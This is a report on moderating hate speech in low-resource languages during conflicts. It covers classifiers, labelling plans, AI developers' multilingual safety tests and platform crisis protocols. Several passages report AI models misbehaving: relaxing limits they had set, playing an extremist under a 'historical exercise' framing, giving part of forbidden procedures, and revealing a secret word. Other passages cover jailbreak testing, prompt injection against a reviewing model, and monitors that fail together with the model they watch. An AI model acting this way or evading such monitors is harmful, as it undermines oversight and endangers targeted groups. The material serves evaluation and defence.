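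The training set has 26,207 texts, mostly from Singaporean forums. Tan and colleagues compared six language models with six human labellers, picked the three that agreed best with the people, and had those three label everything. They also had a language model rewrite about 2,100 comments as chatbot queries. An AI developer could copy this step to turn public posts into example requests to an assistant without exposing anyone's private conversations.

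The classifier had an average F1 score of 0.80 when trained on local comments alone, 0.45 when trained only on public English collections, and 0.82 when trained on both. Its score fell by only 1.5 points when Tan and colleagues added random misspellings and changes of case and punctuation to a Singlish test set.

The classifier was weakest in Tamil, scoring 0.67 on a test where it scored 0.88 in Singlish. None of the six underlying models the team tried represented Tamil well, and Tamil has far more text available than Tigrinya. Building the classifier quickly also depends on a language model that can label reliably and a forum archive that took time to collect. For most low-resource languages, a developer would have to prepare both before the crisis.

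### Two ways to get labels from experts

Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, worked remotely with people in Myanmar in the months before the November 2020 election. A local partner advertised on popular Facebook pages about politics and society. A project manager interviewed the first 12 respondents about politics and computer skills, and the team hired eight, all native speakers living in the country. After an introductory meeting, an expert in Myanmar politics trained them in Burmese in one 90-minute video call, with guidelines in Burmese and English.

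The group collected 226 hateful posts. The gains in the experiments above begin to flatten at roughly that number, but Facebook's terms barred the researchers from sharing the posts, so nobody else could train on them. The army seized power three months after the election, which shows that experts living in the country may suddenly need protection.

For *ALTO*, civil-society organisations in Jordan, Kenya and French-speaking West Africa ran tiplines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger where people could forward abuse they had seen. Participation was uneven, so the team also searched X for terms that the organisations supplied. This gave 4,800 to 8,700 texts per language.

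The team had only some of the texts labelled. It first chose a varied set, then trained a classifier and repeatedly picked the texts the classifier was least sure about, a method called active learning. Two women labelled each selected text, and a third, who had experience in research on gendered disinformation, settled disagreements. After each of the first two batches, the team met the labellers and rewrote unclear rules, such as the one for texts that insult men with slurs for women.

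This produced about 1,000 labelled texts per language. Training on them, together with older collections, raised the share of Swahili abuse that a classifier caught to 78%, twice what gpt-oss-safeguard caught. But the share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged rose from about 7% to about 32%, and it flagged two-thirds of harmless texts about women. On the hypothetical service in the first section, that would mean about 640,000 false alarms a day. The developer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but would lose some of the gain in recall.

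For an AI assistant, a tipline would mainly be useful for showing which slurs and accusations are circulating, so that speakers of the language can write test requests that contain them.

### New slurs and new targets

A conflict can turn an ordinary word into a code, as with *sipangwi* in Kenya, or extend a political label to a whole people, as with "junta" in Ethiopia. Speakers can also use an offensive phrase harmlessly. The French classifier trained on *ALTO* flagged a woman's joke that a man had taken her for *une go facile*, slang for a promiscuous girl, because it did not detect that she was using the phrase ironically about herself.

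Hate speech classifiers lose accuracy on posts newer than their training data, but none of the experiments above measured how fast this happens in a war. The loss could be large, since the Arabic classifier scored 0.70 on the kind of hatred it was trained on but 0.26 on other kinds, and a war can change who is targeted within days.

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful messages that use the old vocabulary and 20% of those that use the new one (invented figures). If the new vocabulary appears in a quarter of harmful messages after one week, recall falls to 65%. If it appears in half after two weeks, recall falls to 50%. The number of flags may hardly change, because the classifier still catches messages that use the old vocabulary.

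Gaim and colleagues used a method that could help find new terms. They trained software on 4.1 million Tigrinya comments to place words that occur in similar contexts close together. Starting from a short list of insults, party names and religious terms, they collected the nearest words in three rounds and ended with 8,728. A developer could repeat this every few days on new messages and show local experts any ordinary word that had moved close to known slurs. Nobody seems to have tried this during a conflict, and the method needs a lot of recent text. It would also have to cover Latin spellings, which appeared in about 64% of the comments that Gaim and colleagues collected.

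### Finding 50 harmful messages

To check a classifier, a developer needs harmful messages that were found without using it. At a prevalence of 0.05%, reviewers must read about 100,000 randomly chosen messages to find 50 harmful ones. Ten reviewers who each read 360 messages a day would need about four weeks. A prevalence this low is realistic, since *ALTO* (Zhang and colleagues) reports 17 cases of online abuse of women in 45,000 posts from Kenya, or 0.04%.

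Reading the messages with the highest scores is much faster. If a band of messages holds a share h of the harm and a share m of the traffic, the number of messages that reviewers must read to find k harmful ones is

n = k / (p × h/m)

where p is the overall prevalence. In the one-day Twitter study, the top 1% of tweets by score held 20% to 40% of the hate, and the top 10% held about 80%. The table applies those results to the invented service with 2,000,000 messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and assumes 30% for the top 1%.

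| Messages by score | Messages | Harmful | Messages read per harmful one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 20,000 | 300 | 67 |
| Next 9% | 180,000 | 500 | 360 |
| Remaining 90% | 1,800,000 | 200 | 9,000 |

Reviewers find 50 harmful messages after reading about 3,300 from the top score band, which ten people can do in a day. These messages are useful for training and for finding new victims or slang. They can't be used to measure recall, because the classifier had already given all of them high scores.

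Estimating recall requires samples from every band, with each harmful message weighted by the number of messages it represents. Suppose flagging the top 10% catches 80% of harmful messages, and reviewers read 2,000 messages from each band. They would find about 30 harmful messages in the top band, each representing 10, and five or six in the middle band, each representing 90. Four times out of five, they would find none in the bottom band, and the developer would conclude that all of the harmful messages, about 800, were in the top two bands and that flagging the top 10% caught them all. One time in five or so, they would find a harmful message in the bottom band, which would represent 900, and the estimated recall would drop to 47%.

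If a check of 2,000 messages from the bottom band finds nothing harmful, the band could still contain as many as 2,700 harmful messages. Finding these is the most important part of the check, because the classifier will probably give a low score to a slur that was not in its training data.

Keyword searches also miss kinds of abuse that nobody thought to look for, though they make labelling far more productive. In the Tigrinya study, 65% of the comments that Gaim and colleagues selected with their expanded word list were abusive, compared with 14% of a random control group.

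A check that takes less work is to collect harmful messages found without the classifier and count how many it flags. On a social network, trusted partners can supply them. If partners report 50 harmful posts and the classifier had flagged 30, its recall on that kind of post is about 60%, though with so few posts the true figure could be from 45% to 74%. For an assistant, native speakers have to write the test messages instead, as they did with 391 cases for LionGuard 2. Such a test covers only the slurs the writers know.

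### A timetable for two weeks

The timetable assumes that the developer has already found a few vetted speakers.

| By | Step | Tested | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Run a large model with a written policy and 5 to 20 examples | On collected posts in 15 African languages | That it works on live messages |
| Day 1 | Run a ready-made multilingual classifier alongside it for dangerous requests | On machine-translated requests | That it handles messages people write themselves |
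| Day 1 | Send the highest-scoring messages to speakers, and start a random sample | The concentration of harm in high scores, on one day of tweets | That this holds in a low-resource language during a crisis |
| Day 3 | Label about 200 texts and train a small classifier with similar foreign examples | The gain from 200 labels, in eight better-resourced languages | That speakers can find and label enough harmful texts in three days |
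| Day 3 | Try the classifier on harmful and harmless messages that speakers have written | The use of such test sets, in peacetime | That they cover the new slurs |
| Day 14 | Reach about 1,000 labels by picking uncertain texts and settling disagreements | In Arabic, French and Swahili for *ALTO* | The two-week deadline |
| Day 14 | Search recent messages for new terms, and retrain every few days | The search method on old comments, and retraining within minutes | That the updates keep up with the conflict |

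Labelling is the hardest part to fit in. If three people each spend one minute on each of 1,000 texts, the work takes 50 hours. At the Tigray study's limit of about an hour a week per person, 25 people would need two weeks. To finish in the same time with only three speakers, a developer would have to ask each of them to spend more than eight hours a week reading abuse aimed at people they may know.

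## What AI developers check, and in which languages

A developer would have to improvise more or less of the two-week timetable depending on what it has already tested in the language. For most low-resource languages, developers publish tests of a model's knowledge but not of its responses to harmful requests.

### Seven languages for harm, 42 for knowledge

With each major model, AI developers publish a system card describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable, for the general public, and Mythos, for vetted organisations, are the same model with different safeguards.

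| Test | Languages | Result for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas, share answered without helping | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian | 94.67% through the API, 99.53% on claude.ai |
| Harmless requests on the same subjects, share refused | The same seven | 0% through the API, 0.34% on claude.ai |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | 42, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa | 94.0% correct |
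| Knowledge of India (MILU) | Ten Indian languages and English | 93.0% correct |

Other companies build Claude into their products through a service called the API. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, Claude also follows standing instructions called a system prompt. Without these instructions, it gave harmful help in response to about 1 in 19 harmful requests, compared with 1 in 213 on the website. An aid organisation that builds a chatbot through the API starts with the higher rate unless it writes its own safety instructions.

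All seven languages in the harm tests belong to the two best-resourced classes in the scheme of Joshi and colleagues. The knowledge test covers 42 languages, including some with far fewer resources, such as Amharic and Somali, but not Tigrinya, Oromo, Burmese or Haitian Creole. The tests therefore show how well Claude answers exam questions in Amharic, but not what it does when somebody asks in Amharic for a leaflet against their neighbours.

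The gap probably has a practical cause. The knowledge test is multiple choice, so once the questions are translated, a program can mark the answers in any language. A harm test produces free text, and a person or program has to judge whether each reply helped an attacker. The requests also have to contain the threats and insults that people in that place use. A developer without Amharic speakers can run the knowledge test in Amharic but would struggle to run a harm test.

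The lack of a harm test matters more when a model scores high on knowledge, because a model that writes fluent Amharic is more useful to propagandists than one that writes it badly. Azime and colleagues found that bad writing has given some accidental protection in African languages. That protection disappears as models improve.

The published averages also hide differences between languages. Anthropic gives one harm figure for all seven. If each language supplied the same number of requests, the overall failure rate of 5.33% could mean 5.33% in every language, or 4% in six of them and 13.3% in the seventh. The knowledge average of 94.0% would be the same if 36 languages scored 95.5% and six scored 85%. (These splits are invented.)

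Anthropic marked replies strictly, and some of the failures are milder than "harmful" suggests. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against the previous model, Claude Opus 5, came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make injecting safer. Targeted violence, the category closest to a pogrom, accounted for less of the shortfall.

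Anthropic ran the harm tests without the real-time automated checks and the later monitoring and investigation that it uses on its live service, so the live service is probably safer than the table implies. But the results describe only the model's own behaviour. They don't show how often Anthropic's monitoring would detect a harmful conversation in Russian, let alone in Tigrinya.

Anthropic also tests long conversations in which a simulated user moves gradually towards a harmful goal. Its policy experts describe the user's persona and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays the user. A new set on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. In some, the user wants networks of fictitious citizens, a government's message adapted for a new audience, or profiles of dissidents. Partial help counts as harmful.

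Through the API, Fable 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor overall but worse on surveillance, violent extremism and biological weapons. Policy experts who read the transcripts found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user called the request a historical exercise. Anthropic does not say which languages were used in these conversations or in the experts' review. Opus 4.6 could probably already play an Amharic-speaking propagandist, but the experts would need an Amharic speaker to judge the replies.

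The percentages above apply only to Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since upgraded. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the upgrade on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new system card, which again has a section on safeguards and harmlessness.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI's testing has a similar gap. For its *o1 System Card* of December 2024, professional translators translated a knowledge test into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. In September 2024, OpenAI reported testing its moderation tool, a classifier that other developers can use for free, in 40 languages. It said the new version was 70% better than the old one in low-resource languages such as Khmer and Swati. Without the old version's score, readers can't tell how much harm the new one still missed.

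Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports a single figure for multilingual safety, the change since the previous model. It does not list the languages.

Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama Guard 3, its 2024 guard model: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. None of these originated in Africa, which is consistent with the model's low scores on the African-language conversations in *UbuntuGuard*. A developer who used the model in Hausa would be using it in a language Meta does not list as supported.

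The Chinese company Alibaba says its Qwen3Guard tool covers 119 languages and dialects. But in tests by Sabadin and colleagues, even the larger version missed most of the hateful sentences in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. A published list of languages is therefore not evidence that the tool works in them.

These documents cover models and software. None of them lists the languages spoken by the people who read flagged conversations, although the number of Burmese speakers at Facebook explained more about what happened in Myanmar than anything else the company disclosed. A developer could publish how many of its reviewers speak each language without revealing how its detection works.

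### A joint test in ten languages

Government institutes have tried to fill part of the gap. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise led by Singapore, with institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The exercise covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

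The work went as follows:

1. The institutes took 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick a model out of its rules.
2. They translated the prompts by hand or by machine, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages got only part of the set.
3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and anonymised the results.
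4. A third model from a different family graded each answer as acceptable or not, and recorded whether it was a refusal.
5. People at each institute graded the same answers in their own languages.

Human graders judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Jailbreaking was the weakest category.

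In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in the same category, and at least one of them handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. Kenya's annotators often got answers that were partly or entirely in English, and some that only repeated the question. Several answers gave part of a forbidden procedure before saying it was illegal. One answer included a secret word after saying the model would not reveal it.

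The grading model also made errors. It marked an answer beginning *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal, and some safe answers as unsafe.

The grading model's grades differed from human grades by more than 5% in six languages. The gap was widest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin Chinese (10.6%), and was between 6% and 9% in Korean, French and Farsi. Kiswahili is not among the six, which seems encouraging for anyone who wants an automated reviewer in a low-resource language.

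The Japanese results show why a low rate of disagreement is weak evidence. Japan's institute published the full counts for 400 answers from each model. Added together, they give:

| | People found the answer unacceptable | People found it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Grading model found it unacceptable | 52 | 0 |
| Grading model found it acceptable | 59 | 689 |

The grading model agreed with people about acceptability in 92.6% of cases, but it caught only 52 of the 111 unacceptable answers, a recall of 47%. Agreement was high because most answers were acceptable and both the grading model and people rated them that way. For the safer of the two models being graded, agreement was 95%, yet the grading model missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable answers. The same problem could have occurred in Kiswahili. On a live service, where harm is far rarer, a program that flagged nothing would agree with people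 almost all the time.

The agreement in Kiswahili may also be partly due to the English in the answers, which the grading model could read well. The Japanese annotators could see the grading model's verdict while they worked, which may have made their own grades more like it. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few annotators and that the results come from a single run.

The exercise ended by February 2025, and the models it used are now old. A current model would probably grade better. The method is still useful to a developer preparing for a crisis, since it needs only a few hundred prompts and a handful of speakers per language. But the prompts would need replacing, because none of the five categories covers incitement against an ethnic group and some of the translated prompts still referred to Japanese celebrities.

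### How developers find misuse

Developers find harmful use partly through automated flags and partly through investigation. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes what happens when the company's systems detect a user planning to harm others. The systems send the conversation to a small team trained on the company's rules. The team can ban the account, and if it sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. A small team can read only a limited number of languages, and in a civil war the local police may be taking part in the violence.

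Anthropic's *Clio* (December 2024) describes software that depends less on individual messages. Claude summarises each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of groups large enough to conceal any one user. In one case this exposed a network of accounts that used near-identical requests to produce search-engine spam, though each request looked harmless alone. Because the analysts read summaries, the method could show them a hundred similar leaflets in Oromo. But Claude would have to understand the Oromo, and it would probably leave out of its summary an ordinary-looking word that had become a slur.

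OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the influence operations they have stopped. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024) described five, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. They produced text in Russian, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, among other languages. Their subjects included the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the Indian elections. In April 2025 Anthropic reported on a business that ran more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for paying clients, and used Claude to decide which posts each persona should like, share or comment on. Some of its material promoted political figures in Kenya.

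Neither report covers the wars in Ethiopia, Myanmar or Sudan. That is only weak evidence that nobody used these assistants to spread hatred there. A system or person must first notice a case, which is less likely in a language with poor classifiers and no reviewers. Investigators often work from tips by other companies, journalists and researchers, who also watch some languages more closely than others. The company then chooses which cases to publish. These reports favour organised campaigns run by governments or businesses, so a man writing one leaflet for his own town would not appear in them even if the company had banned him.

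A calculation shows how little the silence is worth. Suppose there is an even chance that somebody ran a campaign in a given language, and that a company would find and publish a real one 60% of the time if it were in English but 5% of the time if it were in Tigrinya. If no report appears, the chance that there was a campaign falls from 50% to 29% for English, and only to 49% for Tigrinya. (The percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones.)

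### Can a capable model replace the missing reviewer?

A model such as Claude can read far more languages than any review team. A developer could have it read every flagged conversation, or every conversation, using rules written in English. Meta has begun moving moderation of its social networks in this direction.

OpenAI proposed a similar method in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023). An expert writes a policy and labels a few examples. GPT-4 labels the same examples without seeing the expert's answers, then explains its reasoning where they disagree. The expert clarifies the policy and repeats the process. OpenAI said this could cut the time for a rule change from months to hours. In its tests, GPT-4 labelled about as well as people with light training, but experienced moderators did better.

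Developers already use models for much of the grading in their own tests. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes how a Claude model grades answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests and another model checks about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour.

The case for using a model as a reviewer is strongest where nobody else would review the messages. Even the grading model that did poorly in the Japanese test would have been useful there. In the first section's invented service, on a calm day with the stronger classifier, the queue holds 800 harmful and 19,990 harmless messages. A model that caught 47% of the harmful ones would pass on about 375. It flagged none of 689 acceptable answers in the Japanese test, so its true false-positive rate was probably below 0.44%, which would add at most 87 harmless messages. Two people could read that list in a day, while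 ten people reading the original queue in random order would reach about 139 harmful messages in the same time.

The comparison optimistically assumes that the Japanese rates would hold for a different task in a language the model handles less well. But even with a much less precise model, a developer with ten reviewers would probably find more harm than by reading at random.

Using a model as a reviewer also spares people from reading abuse all day and means fewer strangers see private conversations. Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. In the joint exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and the grading model's output sometimes led one of them to reconsider.

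One objection to using one model to monitor another is that both will fail on the same messages. Both learned the language from much the same text, so neither will recognise an insult that came into use last week. If both are versions of one model, they may also judge messages in similar ways. Vij and colleagues chose a grading model from a different family for this reason, but it still often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. This was the most common cause of its disagreements with people.

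How much this matters depends on the share of harmful conversations that pass both models:

U = a × m

Here a is the share of harmful requests that the assistant helps with, and m is the share of those conversations that the reviewer misses. Suppose the assistant helps with 5% of harmful requests, and the reviewer misses 20% of harmful conversations in general. If the two fail independently, m is 20%, and the assistant helps with 1% of harmful requests without the reviewer noticing. If the reviewer misunderstands everything that the assistant misunderstood, m is 100%, and all 5% go unnoticed. The reviewer would still catch 80% of the harmful conversations in an ordinary test set. A developer therefore has to test it on conversations that the assistant got wrong, and few published tests do this.

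Canada's institute examined the Cantonese answers and found that the grading model did not object to an answer that encouraged something malicious, as long as it contained no detailed steps. That standard is reasonable for finding bomb-making instructions but works poorly for incitement, where the encouragement is the harm, so the flaw matters more in a war than in peacetime. A developer could correct it with a clearer policy, but someone who reads Cantonese would have to notice it first.

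Users can also manipulate the reviewing model by writing instructions to it inside a message. In the joint exercise, such attacks succeeded against one tested model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Newer models resist them much better. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, an attacker had an 83.2% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 7.1% chance against Haiku 5.5, but it did not break the results down by language.

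Critics of automated review add that a company with no speakers of a language cannot tell whether the model is right. The model can explain each decision in fluent English, but the explanation is based on the same reading of the message. An English-speaking manager who saw a sensible reason for clearing a post about "cockroaches" would still not know how people were using the word. Checking with a second company's model would expose some errors, but not those that arise because both companies lack the relevant text.

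This objection holds for a company with no speakers of the language, but weakens quickly once it has two or three, because checking a model's reviews takes far less labour than reviewing every conversation. A speaker can check 100 harmful and 100 harmless test conversations in a little over three hours, at a minute each. If the model catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones, its true recall on conversations like these is probably between 71% and 87%. Speakers would have to repeat the check as the vocabulary changed. They would also need to read some conversations the model had cleared, since those contain the errors nobody has thought to test for.

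The model can therefore do most of the reading, provided that people who know the language decide what it should look for and keep checking what it lets through. A developer that has no such people when violence begins can still start using the model that day, but should expect it to find open threats sooner than new slurs. The developer can reasonably let the model limit or refuse without human review in the clearest cases. Only a speaker of the language should clear a conversation that includes a person's name and where to find them, even if no speaker is available for a day.

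## Crisis procedures and how they have performed

Detecting a threat protects people only if someone with the authority to act on it does so. In a crisis, a company may also have to tighten its rules, move staff and change how its service works, and someone has to decide when to start. The best-documented procedure is Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol, which the company announced in August 2022 after the Oversight Board recommended one.

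### Who declares a crisis

Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023) briefly describes how staff assess the risk of imminent harm and then choose measures to suit it, but it doesn't list triggers. Meta consulted more than 50 outside experts while designing the protocol, including specialists in conflict prevention and humanitarian response. The Board asked Meta to publish the protocol as a separate policy, but Meta (2023) declined, saying it was a framework for applying existing rules.

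More detail appeared in Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), which the company updated in June 2025. Before designating a crisis, Meta considers internal signals such as:

- how far reports from users or regulators have increased
- whether its standard tools can follow the relevant posts
- whether its standard review process can enforce the rules accurately and on time

User reports are a weak signal in many low-resource languages, as Ethiopia showed, and they stop when a government cuts off the internet. Failing tools are also hard to notice when few staff read the language. An AI developer gets hardly any user reports, so it would need outside triggers for its crisis procedures, such as a mass killing, an internet shutdown or a warning from a local organisation.

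Once Meta has declared a crisis, it can designate a Temporary High-Risk Location. It then removes calls to bring weapons there or forcibly enter buildings, and may search for incitement before anyone reports it. It can also open an operations centre for a limited period, where engineers, data scientists, policy staff and threat analysts follow events. Meta wrote that such a centre also gathers the training data that classifiers need for a region, so some of the work in the two-week timetable described in the previous sections starts only after violence has begun.

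A crisis team can catch posts that ordinary review misses. During the war in northern Ethiopia, a post on a Facebook page presented as the Tigray government's official page threatened federal soldiers with death unless they surrendered and turned against the prime minister. Users reported the post and software flagged it, but Meta left it up after a first review and removed it only after its crisis team flagged it again.

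### The UK riots of 2024

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport, England. False posts described him as a Muslim asylum seeker, and riots began the next day. Meta designated the UK a high-risk location on 6 August, eight days after the killings and one day before the riots ended.

The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) deals with three Facebook posts from the 2024 riots. One called on people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants lived. The other two were images, probably made with AI, and one of them gave a time and place for a protest. Users reported all three posts, but Meta's automated systems left them up and did so again on appeal. Nobody at Meta looked at them until the Board selected the cases, which Meta announced in December 2024. Meta then removed the first post and defended the images. The Board ruled that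 all three broke Meta's rules.

The posts were in English, the language with the best classifiers, so poor language technology does not explain the delay. The Board asked Meta to set core conditions that would activate the protocol immediately. Meta agreed only to study the idea, arguing that it had to balance speed against consistency and adapt as a crisis changed.

Flexibility has some value, because a false alarm imposes tighter rules on people who don't need them. But the Board did not ask Meta to stop using its judgement in less obvious cases. A company could also automatically activate measures that are easy to reverse, such as sending more items to human reviewers, and let its staff decide on removals.

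The three posts are weak evidence that an earlier declaration would have reduced the violence. None had a large audience, and much of the false information spread on X. Fact-checkers rated as false several posts on Meta's platforms that gave the wrong name for the attacker, and Meta reduced their reach within hours.

Meta says that by the end of 2025 it had written central instructions telling reviewers which kinds of post to pass to specialists during a crisis, including images that could lead to imminent violence.

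### The Israel–Iran war of 2025

Israel bombed Iran on 13 June 2025, and the two countries attacked each other until a ceasefire on 24 June. Meta had kept the protocol active for Israel since October 2023 and activated it for Iran at the start of the war, so it avoided the delay of the previous summer.

On 15 June a Facebook page that presented itself as a news outlet posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings. English text on the video claimed that it showed the Israeli city of Haifa live. The page had 161,000 followers, and the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The video received more than 700,000 views. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) sets out what followed:

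1. Six users reported the video a total of nine times, but Meta's software did not send it to a reviewer.
2. A misinformation classifier put it in a queue for outside fact-checkers on the same day, and they never reached it.
3. After the Board selected the case, Meta's policy staff examined the video and decided that too much time had passed for a warning label.
4. The Board asked who was behind the page. Meta then investigated and disabled three accounts for misrepresenting identity, spam-like behaviour and links to a disabled account, which removed the page and the video.

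Although the crisis protocol was active, Meta's automated moderation kept its usual models and thresholds. Declaring a crisis early achieves little unless it triggers specific changes.

Because no outside partner had flagged the video, Meta also concluded that it posed no risk of imminent harm. The Board found this reasoning unacceptable. It agreed that Meta did not have to remove the video, but said that the company should have labelled it. The Board recommended that the protocol provide staff to look for dangerous false claims without waiting for partners to flag them.

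One video is not enough to estimate how often the protocol fails, and the Board chooses cases that raise problems. Fact-checkers published several articles about the war before the ceasefire, but the unchanged thresholds applied to every post about the war.

Meta's response in Sudan was also slow. In *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* (2024), the Oversight Board overruled Meta's decision to leave up a video of members of a paramilitary group at war with the army holding a prisoner in a vehicle. The Board was concerned about the delay, which it considered a sign of wider problems with enforcement during armed conflicts.

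### Trusted partners

A trusted partner is a local organisation with a priority channel for reporting posts to Meta. The channel matters most for rumours, because Meta removes a false or unverifiable claim under its rule on physical harm only when expert partners judge that it could contribute to imminent violence. In February 2023 the scheme had 465 partners in 122 countries. Meta does not pay them for reporting.

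Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023) is the main outside review. Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media and is itself a partner, collected evidence from 24 partners through interviews, surveys and informal discussions. Almost all had waited more than a month for a reply at some point, and more than a third had waited several months. Internews itself had waited 232 days for a reply to a report of incitement against LGBT people. Every interviewee who had used the channel had reported something they believed would lead to imminent harm.

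After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but not before, Meta typically replied to partners there within 24 to 72 hours. Partners in Ethiopia waited weeks or months for replies to similar reports. Business Insider also found waits of months in Ethiopia, according to the Online Journalism Awards. Meta evidently could reply quickly when it assigned enough people. Access Now's *Regulating digital platforms* calls on companies to allocate such resources based on the severity of threats to human rights, not market value.

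Meta was slow to reply to partners and also dismissed some of their warnings. One partner explained that "go kiss him", posted with a man's details, meant "kill him", but Meta was not interested. Another reported posts that falsely linked a man to Islamic State. Meta replied that the posts broke no rules and removed them only after the man was killed. Two partners stopped reporting altogether.

The channel also had simple design faults. Meta accepted email from no more than six registered addresses per organisation and sent no error message when a report came from any other address, so some reports were probably lost. Partners with a personal contact at Meta bypassed the channel by messaging that person on WhatsApp or Signal. This worked well until the contact changed jobs, and it didn't help organisations that had no such contact.

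Meta blamed the delays from 2019 to 2021 on the pandemic and said it generally expected to deal with reports within one to five days. It also objected that the sample was too small to give an accurate picture. This is partly fair, because Internews could approach only partners it already knew. But Meta had refused to tell its other partners about the review, and it declined to give Internews its average response times.

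The company later published some of those figures in Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025).

| | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | 11,800 | 49,200 |
| Median time to a final reply | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Items that went to the staff who write the rules | More than 40 | More than 600 |

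These figures do not contradict Internews, because a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. On 21 June 2022, Internews sent the report that took 232 days, in a quarter when the median was about one day. If slow cases contained as many items as quick ones, the number of items that took more than five days rose from about 3,700 to 9,300 a quarter, even though the percentage improved. Meta breaks the figures down only by continent, so they don't show Ethiopia's waiting times. They also count a refusal as a resolved case.

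In 2024, only about 1% of reported items reached the people who write the rules, though that share had more than tripled. Meta has also begun asking partners in high-risk countries to suggest terms for its slur lists, but it audits those lists only once a year, which is not often enough during a war.

For an AI assistant, partners could do the same job as a tipline, by showing the developer which material to test for. The developer would need to pay them and give them a named contact with a deputy.

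### Measures that need little reading of the language

Companies can take some crisis measures without understanding each message. Meta lists limits on message rates, distribution and product features among its options for high-risk events. These measures don't depend on reviewers, who are in short supply, but they also affect people who have done nothing wrong.

Some evidence suggests that limits on resharing slow the spread of messages. WhatsApp reported in 2020 that the number of messages that had already been forwarded many times fell by 70% after it limited users to forwarding them to one chat at a time. The limit slows popular messages of every kind, true warnings as much as false ones, and the drop does not show that it prevents violence.

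The evidence for slowing new accounts is more mixed. More than a third of the new Twitter accounts that analysts read during the 2017 Myanmar crisis were not anti-Rohingya, and a limit would have restricted those too. The harmless share is probably far larger among new accounts in general, since the accounts the analysts read had gathered around a likely target.

Checks on how accounts behave may be more precise. Meta did not have to interpret the Haifa video to find that the people running the page had misrepresented themselves. Meta also says it works to detect fake accounts and repeat offenders where its language support is limited. But someone who posts a single accusation from an old account would pass these checks.

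Showing verified information should do little harm, but someone has to verify it and write it in the right language. After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, Facebook opened a page that gathered posts about the disaster. What to Fix's *Crisis Response-ability* reports that the page included posts that Facebook had marked as AI-generated misinformation, and many posts in foreign languages that were irrelevant to the people affected. A page of official advice, translated in advance and checked by a Burmese speaker, would have avoided these problems.

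A company can also lower the score at which a classifier acts and let users appeal afterwards. This finds more harm, but a weak classifier will also flag many harmless messages. In the first section's invented crisis, the weaker classifier flags 75 for every harmful one. Appeals offer limited protection, because someone who reads the language must decide them. Very few of the Arab users who appealed against Facebook's removals in 2021 succeeded, and in the UK riots, Meta's software rejected appeals without human review. A company that lowers its thresholds should therefore limit a message's spread until someone can check it, and delete only the clearest cases.

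| Measure | Cost to ordinary speakers, aid workers and witnesses | Use in an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting resharing | Warnings and appeals for help travel more slowly | None, because people share the text elsewhere |
| Slowing new accounts | Refugees who have lost their phones lose reach, as do people who open a new account for safety | Lower daily limits for new accounts |
| Tightening rate limits | Aid workers cannot send the same advice to many people | A limit on how many versions of one text an account can produce |
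| Showing verified information | Little, unless the source is a party to the fighting | A short safety notice, translated in advance |
| Lowering thresholds, with later appeal | Journalists and witnesses lose posts that document abuses | Stricter refusals for texts that attack a group or locate a person, but not for medical questions or safe routes |

Developers could exempt known aid workers and human rights groups from the limits. But a list of people documenting abuses would be valuable to the forces committing them, so developers would have to protect it as carefully as the conversations.

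A company should also keep a secure copy of what it removes, since footage of an atrocity can serve as evidence in court.

### The EU's crisis rules

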